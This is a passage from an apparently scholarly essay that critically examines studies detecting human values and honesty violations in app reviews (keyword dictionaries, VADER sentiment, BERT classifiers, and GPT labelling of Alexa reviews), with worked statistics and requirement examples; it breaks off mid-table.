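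Social recognition is harder to explain away. One farmer said that neighbours came to her for information and that she felt very proud to know more than hundreds of other women. In another group, women reported that their in-laws no longer made decisions without them. These women clearly enjoy their new standing. Perhaps they rated power low because the portraits make it sound domineering, or because a modest answer seemed proper, especially in a group that puts conformity first. They may also have meant exactly what they ticked, because priorities are relative and someone can be glad of a little respect while caring more about nine other values.

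Two practitioners thought the value of pleasure was missing from the apps. One of them explained that the apps were all text, without pictures, animation or sound, so farmers might not find them interesting. No focus group complained of a lack of pleasure, but several asked for pictures and video because they had trouble reading. The practitioners and the farmers wanted the same change and disagreed only about the value behind it, so the developer can make the change without resolving that disagreement.

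The absence of conformity is more interesting. Conformity means holding back from acts that would upset other people, and an app can affect it, though few people would expect that of a weather app. One practitioner praised a payment feature that let women buy and sell without their husbands' help. Another team, reading that conformity was these users' highest value, might make the same feature require the husband's approval for each purchase. In their paper on the factor analysis, Shams and colleagues warn that a subjugated population may hold values that reflect its subjugation, and that an app serving those values could make matters worse. They suggest research into when apps should nudge users towards other values, but do not say who would decide which values need changing.

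The focus groups provide direct evidence that the methods mostly measure different things. When Shams asked the women about their lives in general, their answers pointed to 15 further values, including family, ambition, entertainment and social power, which they did not expect a farming app to reflect. The researchers left these values out of the results as irrelevant to apps. The omitted values are probably closer to what Schwartz means by values than much of what stayed in, and comparing them with the survey would have been useful. Instead, the abstract of Shams's doctoral thesis (Shams (2022), in *Operationalizing Values in Mobile Applications*) first names conformity and security as the farmers' most important values and then refers to "their 22 preferred values", as if both came from one ranking.

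At least 13 women took part in both the survey and a focus group, so the researchers could, with little work, check whether those who praised the apps for wealth had scored higher on power than the rest. The team didn't enter the women's names with the data, so someone would have to match them, with the women's consent, using the paper forms in a locked cabinet at Monash. Thirteen is a small sample for statistics, and a developer might learn more by asking each woman what she wanted the prawn money for.

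## Twelve popular apps: searching 22,119 reviews for value words

Shams and colleagues read their 1,522 reviews of farming apps one by one. Popular apps like TikTok typically receive thousands of reviews a day, too many to read that way. *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (Obie, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a program that searches reviews for words connected with Schwartz's values. If these words make up enough of a review that isn't positive, the program marks it as reporting a value violation. The team, most of them also at Monash, wanted to know which violations users report most, which reports other users support, and which app features the reports concern.

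### How the program flags a review

The team chose 12 apps from Google Play with different audiences: Pinterest, TikTok, Telegram, Tripadvisor, Minecraft, Monopoly, the photo editor PicsArt, the to-do list Any.do, the fitness app TrainingPeaks, the parking apps PayByPhone and Cellopark, and the banking app CBA. They collected the latest 2,000 reviews of each, except for Cellopark, which had only 607, so TrainingPeaks counts about as much as TikTok in the totals. After dropping reviews of fewer than three words, they had 22,119. The latest 2,000 reviews may cover a day or two for one app and years for another, so a single bad update could shape the results for a very popular app.

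Two of the researchers then built a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms for Schwartz's value items. They first tried WordNet, a database of word meanings, but it had no synonym for "helpful" and listed "chair" for "moderate". They used an online thesaurus and the Merriam-Webster dictionary instead, and kept only the entries they considered relevant. Their dictionary covers 50 of the usual 58 items. They found no adequate single words for the other eight, which are phrases such as "mature love" and "protecting the environment".

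The program corrects the spelling of each review, removes very common words such as "this" and "is", and reduces the remaining words to their stems so that different forms of a word match. The dictionary includes antonyms, so "fraud" is listed under honesty. Dictionary matches alone therefore don't show whether a review praises a company as honest or complains that it is dishonest.

For that, the program uses VADER, a free tool that estimates how positive or negative a text is. VADER has a list of about 7,500 words and other expressions, which human raters scored from −4 to +4. According to its page on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, "horrible" scores −2.5, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1. VADER adds up the scores in a text, with adjustments for things like negation, and converts the sum *s* to a number between −1 and +1:

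compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

Obie and colleagues treat a compound score of at least 0.05 as positive. For each value item, the program also calculates

share = number of words in the review that belong to the item / number of words in the review

and it flags a violation if the share is at least 5% and the compound score is below 0.05.

Suppose someone writes, "Horrible update. Where do I find my photos?" Removing the common words leaves "horrible", "update", "find" and "photos". The dictionary lists "find" under curiosity, an item of self-direction, so curiosity's share is one word in four, or 25%. Only "horrible" has a sentiment score, which gives a compound score of −2.5 / √(6.25 + 15), or −0.54. The program therefore reports that the app violates the user's curiosity. If the review had begun "Great update", the score would have been +0.62 and the program would have reported nothing.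 With "New update", the score would have been 0, but the program would still have reported a violation because it counts neutral reviews as well as negative ones.

The researchers set the 5% threshold so that one stray keyword wouldn't be enough to label a review, but one keyword is still enough in a review of 20 words or fewer. If the threshold is more than 5%, as the paper says in one place, the limit is 19 words. The limit is probably higher in practice because the program seems to count words after removing the common ones, so the original review could have 35 or 40.

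The sentiment threshold also affects which reviews the program can flag. One version of VADER's documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, gives 0.5 as the typical threshold for positive text, ten times the paper's. A review whose only emotional word is "good" has a compound score of 0.44, so the program treats it as positive and ignores it. With the higher threshold, the review would be neutral and the program could flag it.

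### What the program found

The program produced 5,851 flags, which the paper reports as 26.5% of the reviews. For each of the ten categories, the table shows its share of the flags, the most frequent item, and a few words from the paper's example review.

| Value category | Flags | Share of flags | Most frequent item | From the example review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2,068 | 35.3% | helpful (1,667) | "completely useless for me" |
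| Self-direction | 1,500 | 25.6% | curiosity (792) | "could not even find out" |
| Hedonism | 1,142 | 19.5% | pleasure (876) | "so frustrating" |
| Achievement | 337 | 5.8% | intelligent (158) | "just stupid" |
| Security | 265 | 4.5% | healthy (83) | "anxiety" |
| Universalism | 256 | 4.4% | a world at peace (93) | "strife" |
| Power | 120 | 2.1% | wealth (79) | "debt" |
| Stimulation | 76 | 1.3% | excitement in life (36) | "unbelievably dull" |
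| Tradition | 54 | 0.9% | devout (27) | "apathetic" |
| Conformity | 33 | 0.6% | politeness (17) | "rude" |

The category totals add up to 5,851. Since the program can assign several values to one review, this is probably the number of flags, not the number of flagged reviews. If so, fewer than 26.5% of the reviews have at least one flag.

The two parking apps, PayByPhone and Cellopark, have the most flags relative to their number of reviews, about 39 per 100 each, compared with about seven for TrainingPeaks. Parking apps may go against more of their users' values, but people who review them may well have just received a fine, and a program that measured only annoyance could produce the same ranking. The team could have tested this by counting how often the value words appear in positive reviews. If "find" is just as common there, it is weak evidence of a violation.

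Obie and colleagues also counted the likes that other users gave to flagged reviews, as a sign of agreement. Reviews flagged for self-direction and benevolence had the most likes in total. But these two categories have 61% of all flags, so they would probably collect most of the likes even if other users did not especially agree with them.

### How many of the flags are right

To test the program, two researchers with experience in this field labelled 709 reviews by hand. They first practised on 143 reviews each, checked 20 of each other's labels and discussed their differences. They then divided the 709 between them and checked a sample of each other's work. Most reviews were therefore labelled by only one researcher, and the paper reports no kappa or other measure of how often the two agreed before discussion.

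Measured against these labels, the program has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.83, so about three in ten flags are wrong and the program misses about one violation in six. These errors partly cancel out, and we can estimate the true rate by correcting for both. If 69% of the 5,851 flags are right, about 4,040 are real violations. If these are 83% of all the violations in the reviews, the total is about 4,860, or 22% of the 22,119 reviews (counting one violation per review, as the paper does).

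This estimate assumes that violations are about as common in the 709 hand-labelled reviews as in the full set, because precision depends on how common violations are. If violations made up 30% of the hand-labelled reviews, the same precision and recall would mean that the program wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At that rate, false alarms would account for more than half of the flags in the full set, and the corrected violation rate would be about 16% instead of 22%.

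The overall figures are also a poor guide to the smaller categories. Three items, "helpful", "pleasure" and "curiosity", supply 57% of all flags, so they largely determine the precision. Even if all 33 conformity flags were wrong, the overall precision would hardly change.

### Tamed parrots and apathetic support

The paper prints an example review for each value item. The authors presumably picked these as good illustrations, so they are a fair basis for judging the labels.

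Some of the matches are convincing. One reviewer complains of a "dishonest subscription system" that nobody can cancel, and the program flags honesty. Another doesn't want a planner that tries to control his phone, and the program flags independence. In both cases the keyword matches the reason for the complaint, and a developer would learn something from it.

Many others are accidents of vocabulary. A Minecraft player reports that after he and his cousin "tamed parrots" they began to hear monsters. The thesaurus connects "tamed" with "obedient", so the study counts this bug as one of its two violations of obedience, an item of conformity. It counts a complaint that a company's support is "apathetic" as a violation of devoutness, which belongs to tradition. It lists a review about a couple whose shared grocery list failed to update, leaving them with a year's worth of salt, under family security,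 apparently because the review mentions a partner and a household. It lists a Telegram user's worry about unofficial versions of the app under national security. Its example of a loyalty violation comes from a customer who says that he himself has been loyal for 30 years.

A thesaurus groups words that share one of their senses, and the program can't distinguish which sense a reviewer intends. This matters most for common words. "Find" can express curiosity, but app reviewers mostly use it when they are looking for buttons or old files. Curiosity still accounts for 792 of the 1,500 flags for self-direction. Privacy, the value software engineers would most likely consult such a study about, accounts for 103. The stemmer the team used also reduces "helpful" to "help", so a reviewer's request for help can count as a violation of helpfulness.

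An app's subject also affects its flags. Monopoly supplies 69 of the 120 violations of power, while the other 11 apps average fewer than five each. The power category includes wealth, and Monopoly is a game about getting rich, so its players mention money and property even when they're complaining about something else, such as the dice. Monopoly also has the most flags for achievement, 74, perhaps because "losing" is a keyword for "successful".

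The low figures for tradition and conformity are no more reliable. Words like "devout" and "obedient" are rare in app reviews, and the dictionary leaves out "honouring of parents and elders" and "accepting my portion in life", which were too hard to reduce to keywords. A Muslim user who complains that a calendar doesn't show Ramadan may well be reporting a violation of tradition, but the program will miss her complaint if it contains none of the dictionary's words. We can't conclude from these figures that the 12 apps respect tradition, or that their users don't care about it.

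Psychologists have tested a value dictionary much more thoroughly. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues started from more than 20,000 candidate words, and at least two experts judged which of Schwartz's categories, if any, each word belonged to. The researchers kept the 1,068 words that tended to occur with others of the same category in fiction, blogs and essays. They then compared people's use of these words with their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. In essays people wrote about their values and recent behaviour, word use correlated with the answers for seven of the ten categories, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.31. In Facebook posts, it did so for six, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.16. Power, security and conformity showed no significant correlation in either.

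Their dictionary instead estimates what a writer cares about, so both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, whether the writer is pleased or not. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who wants to detect values in app reviews with keywords. Ponizovskiy and colleagues included only Facebook users who had written at least 200 words, and they warn that the method works better for personal diaries than for warehouse logbooks. If we can learn so little about whether a person values conformity from over a thousand tested words, we will learn less from a single untested word in a ten-word complaint about a crash. Later researchers have mostly stopped using keywords. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, for instance, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) filter out irrelevant posts, then use a language model and a trained classifier.

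### Does an unhelpful app violate benevolence?

The main finding is that benevolence is the most violated category, but "helpful" accounts for 1,667 of its 2,068 flags, or 81%. Without that item, benevolence would have 401 flags and come third, well behind self-direction and hedonism. Without "curiosity" as well, hedonism would be first. "Helpful" was also the most common item when Perera and colleagues sorted research papers. The reason is similar in both cases, as nearly everything people make is meant to help somebody.

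In his later list of 19 values, Schwartz splits benevolence into caring, which is devotion to the welfare of one's own group, and dependability, which is being a reliable and trustworthy member of it. Both concern what a person wants to do for others. A reviewer who calls an app useless wants to receive help, and he may want it very much even if he does not care about other people's welfare.

The label is partly justified, because Schwartz also holds that people use their values to judge the actions of others. Someone who cares about benevolence may resent a company that ignores its customers' problems, and could reasonably say that this goes against her values. This reasoning fits many of the 339 flags for honesty, which is also an item of benevolence, because they concern deliberate acts such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. It fits unintended bugs less well. A company's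 concern for strangers would also fit universalism better than benevolence, which is about people one knows.

Most of these reviews, then, are probably complaints that the app doesn't do its job, rather than comments about benevolence in Schwartz's sense. Such complaints are useful, but developers already have a name for them and can look for them without a theory of values.

The "completely useless for me" review comes from a disabled user who couldn't find a parking place at a hospital with the app and can't walk far to pay at a machine. The paper's table uses the review as the example for "helpful", but earlier in the paper Obie and colleagues use it to illustrate a loss of independence, which belongs to self-direction. A developer can write the requirement without choosing between the two. The app must cover the hospital's car parks or state clearly that it doesn't, so that people find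 out before they set off. But independence, unlike "helpful", explains why the problem is more serious for this user than for a driver who can easily walk to the machine, and so why the developer should fix it first.

### What reviews are good for

Obie and colleagues make a fairly modest case for their method. Reviews already exist in large numbers, cost almost nothing to collect and often mention the feature that caused the trouble. The authors give the example of a user who complains that an app took her money at the end of a free trial without a warning. They interpret this as a request for transparency, which the developers can meet in the next update. (The warning would be a good idea under any name.)

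The team connected violations with features using an existing tool that extracts phrases such as "set reminders" from app descriptions and reviews by looking for typical grammatical patterns. The paper then lists one feature per app with the values it violates. "Tap & pay" in the banking app is listed as violating helpfulness, "set reminders" in Any.do as violating responsibility, and "parking payment" in Cellopark as violating curiosity. The paper doesn't give the number of reviews behind each pair, but responsibility has only 29 flags across all 12 apps. A developer couldn't do much with the claim that paying for parking violates curiosity, but if she read the reviews behind it, she would probably find a few that describe something she can fix. In that case the program is useful for sorting reviews, even if the value it assigns them matters little.

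The authors regard mining reviews as reactive, because it can begin only after users have had a bad experience. They think it should come second to participatory methods, in which users help establish what matters to them before anyone builds the product. They also suggest replacing the dictionary with machine learning once more labelled reviews are available. The study is part of a larger project, described in Monash University's *Values-oriented defect fixing for mobile software*, that aims to find and repair "values-violating defects" in apps. Its successor, *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps* (2022), covers only violations of honesty.

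### Who writes reviews

Even a perfect detector would find only the values of people who write reviews. Tizard, Rietz and colleagues surveyed 1,040 software users for *Voice of the Users* (2021) and found that 18% had ever written an app review. The figure was 20% for men and 15% for women. It was 27% for people who had worked in the software industry and 16% for everyone else. Users between 35 and 44 were the most likely to have written one (34%) and those under 18 the least (7%), so the reviews of apps such as Minecraft and TikTok may underrepresent young users. The researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach, and 62% of the participants were students, so the figures for the general public may be quite different.

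*Gender and user feedback*, a study of 919 reviews from eight countries, found signs that men and women write different numbers of reviews but that the content, tone and ratings are similar. A gender imbalance among reviewers may therefore not skew the content much. The search still underrepresents groups that hardly write reviews at all, and it misses people who write in other languages because its dictionary contains only English words.

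People's reasons for writing reviews also affect the results. In a survey by Tizard and colleagues, 65% of those who had written app reviews did so to show appreciation and 35% to show dissatisfaction (they could choose several reasons). About a third had written only when the app asked them to. A company that asks for a review just after a user has won a game will get happier reviews, and fewer flags, than one that asks after a failed payment. In a second survey, of 936 users, the main reasons for not writing about a problem were that people looked for an existing answer, found another app or thought a solution would take too long. The reviews may therefore miss users who are unhappy enough to stop using an app.

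For all these reasons, 26.5% of reviews, or 22% after correction, is not the share of users whose values an app violates. The counts also can't be used to rank users' values, because people complain about what goes wrong, not about what matters most to them. The counts are better suited to tracking one app over time. If flags for honesty triple in the week after PayByPhone changes its payment screen, and the program and the number of reviews have stayed the same, those reviews are worth reading. The program's mistakes matter less in this comparison because most of them would affect the weeks before and after the change equally.

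Such a comparison can't reveal violations that users don't know about, as when menstruation apps passed their details to Facebook.

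## Honesty alone: sorting complaints into kinds of dishonest design

After searching reviews for about fifty values at once, Obie and several colleagues studied honesty alone. In *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps*, they set out to build a better detector for complaints about dishonesty and to find out what kinds of dishonesty users report. One of their reasons was that benevolence, the category that contains honesty, was the most violated in the earlier search. That is a weak reason, since most of the benevolence flags were for "helpful", not honesty.

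Their better reason for focusing on honesty was that dishonest apps had begun to get companies into trouble with regulators. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission sued the dating company Match over its advertising, billing and cancellation practices. According to internal documents, users needed more than six clicks to cancel. Shaw Academy, an online school, charged students who had cancelled their free trials in time, and had to refund about $50,000 after an investigation by the Australian consumer regulator. In both cases somebody could point to the screen or the charge that was wrong, which is hard to do when an app is said to violate a value such as curiosity.

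### From 236,660 reviews to 401

The team combined all 22,607 of its own reviews of the twelve popular apps with 214,053 from another group's collection, covering 713 apps in all. They kept the 4,885 reviews that contained at least one of 48 words related to honesty. One researcher read these over eight weeks, a second checked the labels, and they settled their disagreements in meetings. Only 401 of these, or 8%, reported a violation. Presumably many of the rest contained phrases like "to be honest". As in the earlier study, the researchers report no kappa.

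They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, on the 401 violations and 401 of the rejected reviews. This was a sensible choice because both sets contain honesty words, so a classifier can't tell them apart by spotting those words and has to use the rest of the review. To allow this, the team used BERT, an early language model, to turn each review into 768 numbers that reflect its words in context.

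The best of five classifiers, a support vector machine, had a precision of 0.949 and a recall of 0.841. In a longer version of the study in 2023, the team added two more, and a deep neural network did best, with 0.911 and 0.932. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.892 for the support vector machine and 0.921 for the neural network. These are exactly the scores that a single test on 81 reviews, a tenth of the set, would give with 44 violations among them. The support vector machine would have found 37 of the 44 and raised two false alarms, while the network would have found 41 and raised four. The support vector machine would then have made nine errors and the network seven, a difference too small to show which is better.

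The precision would also be much lower in use, where far fewer than half of the reviews are violations. When the team tested the network on another 401 rejected reviews, it wrongly flagged 23% of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,040 of the 4,484 harmless reviews that contain honesty words. It would also find about 374 of the 401 violations, so its precision would be 374 / 1,414, or 26%. This could still save a company a lot of reading. The 2022 paper claims that its classifier is 262 times better than random guessing, but it compares the classifier's score on the balanced set with the score for guessing on the full collection. Guessing on the balanced set would have an F1 score of about 0.5, so the classifier is less than twice as good.

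Nobody knows how many violations the 48 words missed, because the team labelled only reviews that contained them.

### Ten kinds of dishonesty

The researchers next sorted the 401 violations by hand. They started without a list of kinds and built one as they read, a procedure called open coding. Some reviews belong to more than one kind, so the counts add up to 458.

| Kind of violation | Reviews | Example of a complaint |
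|---|---|---|
| Unfair fees | 106 | A parking app takes its service fee a second time when a driver extends her stay |
| Cheating systems | 93 | A board game freezes whenever the player is about to beat the computer |
| No service | 64 | A driver gets a parking ticket because the app failed |
| False advertisements | 55 | Screenshots in the store show a watch app doing things it can't do |
| Unfair cancellation and refund policies | 48 | Signing up takes one button in the app, but cancelling requires a visit to a website |
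| Delusive subscriptions | 33 | Tapping a notice about "enabling notifications" starts a paid subscription |
| Fraudulent-looking apps | 29 | A user calls the app a fraud and gives no reason |
| Inaccurate information | 15 | A parking app's "Recent" button offers the wrong car park first |
| Impersonation | 9 | Stickers suggest that the city council has approved a parking app, and it hasn't |
| Deletion of reviews | 6 | A user's negative review disappears |

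The three largest kinds are the most doubtful examples of dishonesty. The team included unfair fees because their dictionary's definition of honesty covers fairness, but a company can state a high price openly. One reviewer in this group was annoyed at having to buy extra boards for a Monopoly game he had already paid for. The freezing board game may have a bug, and players often think fair dice are rigged. The researchers say they recorded what users perceived and did not check whether it was true. That is reasonable for a study of complaints, but a developer has to find out which accusations are correct before deciding what to fix.

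The 2023 version adds that games account for 29% of the violations and medical apps for 0.2%. It suggests that competition tempts game developers into dishonest design, while regulation restrains developers of medical apps. These percentages are shares of the 401 violations, not rates per review, so they may mainly reflect which apps were in the collection. Many of the examples appear to come from Monopoly and the two parking apps in the earlier study.

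### From a complaint to a requirement

One reviewer signed up for a free trial, cancelled three full days before it ended, and was charged $38 anyway. The developer promised a full refund within seven to ten days, but the money never came. The complaint belongs under unfair cancellation and refund policies.

The developer's first job is to find out what happened. The reviewer mentions attempts to blame Google, so perhaps the cancellation reached one company's system and not the other's. Whether anyone meant to cheat matters for the company's reputation and possibly in court, but the product needs the same requirements either way:

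| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| If a user cancels before the trial ends, the system takes no payment. | Cancel test accounts three days, one hour and one minute before the end, move the clock forward and look for charges. |
| Users can cancel inside the app, in no more steps than they needed to sign up. | Count the steps. |
| After cancelling, users receive a message that gives the date and confirms that they will not have to pay. | Cancel and read the message. |
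| The company refunds any charge it made after a cancellation within ten days. | Compare the dates of all such charges and refunds. |

These are value requirements if the team records honesty as the reason. The company offered a trial that people could leave without paying, and it should keep its word. The second requirement draws on other complaints of the same kind, and the ten days come from the developer's own promise. Another team might choose five days, and it could not work out from the value of honesty which number is right.

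With only the label "benevolence", the team would know that users felt badly treated, but might respond with a longer trial or friendlier emails and still charge people who had cancelled. The label "honesty" rules out that response, and "cancellation and refunds" identifies the part of the product to look at. For this one complaint, a developer could have written the first requirement straight from the review. The categories are more useful to a team whose app has no reviews yet, because they can check their own sign-up screen for the ten kinds before release.

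The researchers also want app stores to impose some of these requirements on everyone. They suggest at least two confirmation steps before any in-app subscription or purchase, a reminder before a free trial ends, and casino-style audits of games played for money.

### What developers say about it

For the 2023 version, the team surveyed 70 app developers through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and interviewed three more. The 73 developers had, on average, less than three years' experience with mobile apps. When asked who was responsible for honesty violations, they chose product owners most often (23% of all choices), followed by developers (21%) and managers (19%).

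Many developers blamed the wish for more revenue. One had heard of colleagues who put more research into tricking people out of money than into a good idea for an app. Others mentioned competition, which pushes companies to exaggerate, as well as careless design, poor testing and superficial checks by the app stores. Some blamed the users, who don't read what they sign up for or call an app a scam because they have come across others that were. The developer of a gay dating app had received a wave of reviews in a single day, all from Russia, calling it a scam. A detector that treats reviewers' claims as true would count all such reviews as violations.

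Participants said that dishonest design can damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. They also described stress and shame among developers, who get the blame for decisions made above them. Their remedies include treating honesty as a requirement from the start, testing with a wide range of users, adding confirmation steps and describing the app truthfully in the store. One participant answered at length about encryption, which protects data but doesn't prevent hidden fees. Another pointed out that developers sometimes can't fix a violation because it is company policy.

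This last answer limits what a detector can achieve. About 77% of the participants agreed that accurate automatic detection would be useful, though none had tried the team's tool. A detector would help a company that charges people by mistake. But a company that makes cancelling difficult on purpose already knows why its customers are angry, so an app store or a regulator would make better use of the detector there.

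### Ethical concerns without Schwartz

Schwartz's theory contributed little to the ten kinds of dishonesty beyond the word "honesty". The researchers got the rest from a dictionary and from the reviews. Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024), in *The Best Ends by the Best Means*, did not use the theory at all. They object that it comes from psychology and includes items such as "humble" that don't fit software well. They started with David Wright's 2011 framework for assessing the ethical impact of information technology, merged or dropped the parts they thought too academic for app reviews, and added nine concerns found while reading. Their final list has 16 items, including privacy, safety, accessibility, addiction, censorship, cyberbullying and scams.

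They collected more than five million reviews of ten products, including TikTok, Uber, Zoom and Amazon's Alexa app. Only one review in a first random sample of 50 raised an ethical concern, so they searched with 109 keywords, and later searched again for concerns that were still rare. Of the 3,101 reviews they finally labelled, 62% raised an ethical concern. Because the reviews were selected this way, that percentage doesn't show how common such concerns are among users. The finding that censorship, identity theft and safety came up most often also partly reflects what they searched for.

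Their labels are better tested than those in the honesty study. Two people practised over nine rounds, reached a kappa of 0.91 on the final set, and then discussed their remaining disagreements. Concrete categories probably helped, because two readers will more easily agree that a review is about a scam than that it is about benevolence. Only 11% of the reviews raised more than one concern.

A fine-tuned BERT model detected concerns with an F1 score of 0.94, and the best classifiers scored 0.83 at sorting them into 12 of the 16 categories. Tjikhoeri and colleagues warn that the keyword search made the task easier by cutting the vocabulary from about 836,000 words to 15,000. They expect their model to do worse on unfiltered reviews.

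One odd result of the list is that addiction is the top concern for Vinted, an app for selling used clothes. It accounts for 41 of 79 reviews, but most of these users wrote that they were "addicted" because they loved the app. The team counted them anyway, reasoning that heavy use can be harmful even if the user is happy. This may be right, but it's a judgement about what is good for people rather than a report of what they value.

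Dishonesty is spread over several of the 16 concerns. A complaint from a passenger who saw an estimate of 39 rupees and paid 100 falls under scams, misleading advertisements have their own category, and unclear data collection falls under transparency. This split does little harm to a developer, since each label suggests something to check. Tjikhoeri and colleagues also record whether the harm happened in the app or in the physical world, so that a team can deal with a dangerous driver before a confusing menu. But a list of concerns can't be compared with a survey of users' values, and there is no theory of which concerns conflict. The list also leaves out pleasure and tradition, which are not ethical problems but may matter a great deal to users. Schwartz's categories cover these and allow the comparison, but their labels are often too broad to act on.

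The choice of categories affects where studies of honesty are placed. In a literature review, *Ethical software requirements from user reviews*, Sorathiya and Ginde (2024) sorted 47 studies under eight requirements: privacy, security, accessibility, accountability, transparency, fairness, safety and social solidarity. Their table lists 30 of the studies under privacy and only ten under accountability. Honesty isn't one of the eight, so they put the two honesty studies under accountability, transparency and fairness. Their advice on transparency, based on studies of mental health apps, would also fit the case of the man with the $38 charge. They recommend showing the full cost at the start, sending a reminder before taking any payment, and stating how long a trial lasts and whether users must cancel it themselves.

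Sorathiya and Ginde (2026), in *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, examined 37 studies and found that this imbalance has persisted, with far more work on privacy and security than on fairness, accountability and safety. They think researchers prefer the concerns that are easiest to measure.

Newer detectors try to avoid the keyword search. *Beyond Keywords* (2024) and *CMER* (2025) both describe a two-step method. First, a natural language inference program, which judges whether one statement follows from another, compares each review with statements written for that type of app. A large language model then picks out the real concerns from the reviews that pass. *CMER* tested the method on privacy and security complaints about investment apps, not on honesty. It should still suit honesty well, because a statement like "the user had to pay after cancelling"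 can match a review that contains no word for lying or fraud. The ten kinds of violation would be a good source of such statements.

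## Amazon Alexa: 1,003 reviews labelled by hand, and 18 labelled again by language models

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has to interpret spoken requests, often in a noisy kitchen and from a whole household. People usually talk to it through an Echo smart speaker and set things up with a phone app. *Human Value Requirements in AI Systems* (2023), by Rifat Ara Shams and four colleagues, analysed reviews of this app to find value requirements for an AI system. The researchers focused on AI because it has such large effects on society and engineers had little guidance on handling values in specific AI products.

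The team found 34 values in 1,003 reviews. They concluded that the app addressed only one of these, self-discipline, and ignored 23, including freedom, equality and obedience. The reviews were mixed on the other ten. The researchers think their approach could also work for other AI systems. They presented the study in September 2023. That month, in *Previewing the future of Alexa*, Rausch (2023) announced a version built on generative AI. Amazon began to release it as Alexa+ in 2025, so the reviews describe an older product.

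### What "ignored" can mean

A complaint can show that the product let somebody down, but not that Amazon never considered the value, as the word "ignored" suggests. In *The Alexa Personality*, a page for developers, Amazon describes Alexa as polite and honest, and says it wants Alexa to look after customers' privacy and adapt to their disabilities and speech patterns. Reviewers complained about all of these. Companies can publish such aims without doing much about them. But the difference between overlooking a value and failing to deliver it matters to developers, because an overlooked value needs a new requirement, while one the company planned for needs repairs and better tests.

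The workshop's organisers, Gervasi, Marchetto and Daneva, summarise the result a little more cautiously in *Report of the 8th Workshop on Empirical Requirements Engineering (EmpiRE 2023)*. They write that the app "mostly ignored" the 23 values, so some of them may also have received a little praise.

How a value is classified also depends on how many reviewers mention it. Suppose 80% of the comments on every value are complaints, and a value counts as mixed once it has both complaints and praise. If only three people comment on a value, there is about a 51% chance that all three will complain (0.8³ = 0.51), which would make the value look ignored. If 30 people comment, there will almost certainly be some praise, and the value will look mixed. Some of the 23 may therefore just be values that few people wrote about, and the totals don't show how many reviews each value had.

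Some values, such as obedience and equality, are also unlikely to attract praise, because people notice them mainly when they are missing. A satisfied user may write that Alexa plays her favourite songs, but she won't write that it obeys her or treats her as an equal. A study of reviews would therefore probably find such values ignored even in a fairly good product.

### Eighteen reviews and one prompt

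*Exploring Qualitative Research Using LLMs* (Bano, Zowghi and Whittle, 2023) compared the labels from the Alexa study with labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. All three researchers had co-written the Alexa study, for which a single analyst had labelled the reviews using Schwartz's theory. They gave both models just 18 of these reviews because they were more interested in the reasons for the labels than in the statistics.

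The prompt was the same for every review. It included the context that the text came from a user of Amazon Alexa, and instructions to classify the text by Schwartz's theory, with both a main value and a sub-value, and to give a reason. It did not include a list of the values or any definitions, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about the theory in training.

The language models used Schwartz's ten categories, but many of their sub-values are not his value items. For example, GPT-3.5 gave "restraint", "competence" and "novelty", and GPT-4 gave "control". These words come from the sentences in which Schwartz defines conformity, achievement, stimulation and power. The human analyst mostly used the value items, so the sub-values could seldom match. Bano and colleagues' agreement figures are therefore meaningful only for the categories. Their appendix prints all the labels, so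 readers can also calculate Cohen's kappa.

| Who agreed | Same category | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-3.5 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 0.25 |
| Human and GPT-4 | 5 of 18 (28%) | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 0.50 |
| All three | 4 of 18 (22%) | |

A sample of 18 supports only very rough conclusions. Six matches out of 18 are compatible with a true match rate between about 16% and 56%. Even the models' greater agreement with each other could be luck. On eight reviews, GPT-3.5 agreed with either the other model or the human, but not both, and on six of those it agreed with the other model. Eight coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

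Bano and colleagues write that they chose the 18 reviews at random, but the analyst had labelled each one with a different value, from curiosity to intelligence. Even if all 34 values were equally common, 18 random reviews would all have different values less than once in 250 attempts, and it would happen even less often if some values were more common than others. Perhaps the researchers picked at random within each value. That would be a good way to cover a range of cases, but it gives rare values as much weight as common ones, so the agreement rates can't be extended to the full 1,003 reviews.

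Bano and colleagues worry that the agreement between the models points to an "AI echo chamber", in which researchers who rely on such tools all reach the same interpretation. That could happen, but two models from the same company are a poor test of it. The study also has no second human analyst, as they acknowledge, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5, which matched the first analyst on six reviews, did worse than another trained person would have.

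Agreement doesn't make a label correct either. Two of the four unanimous reviews mention the value by name, so a keyword search could have found both. In one, the user asks when "politeness" began to cost anything, and in the other, the user calls Alexa a "privacy and security nightmare". In a third review, a user praises Alexa as a source of Wikipedia articles, history and weather reports, and all three labels are universalism. But a user can like these features without caring much about tolerance or the welfare of all people.

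Both models are now obsolete. *AI won't replace qualitative researchers* (Compton, 2026), a more recent comparison, found the output of language models almost identical to a human researcher's analysis. The disagreements over the Alexa reviews are still worth studying, because better models would not remove most of their causes.

### "Alexa doesn't listen to me"

Four of the 18 reviews make much the same complaint.

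| Review | Human analyst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa doesn't listen properly and "has a mind of its own" | Self-direction (freedom) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
| "Alexa doesn't listen to me" | Conformity (obedience) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
| Alexa has suddenly stopped responding to everyday commands | Power (authority) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |
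| Alexa is like the reviewer's dog, with "selective hearing" | Achievement (intelligence) | Conformity (restraint) | Power (control) |

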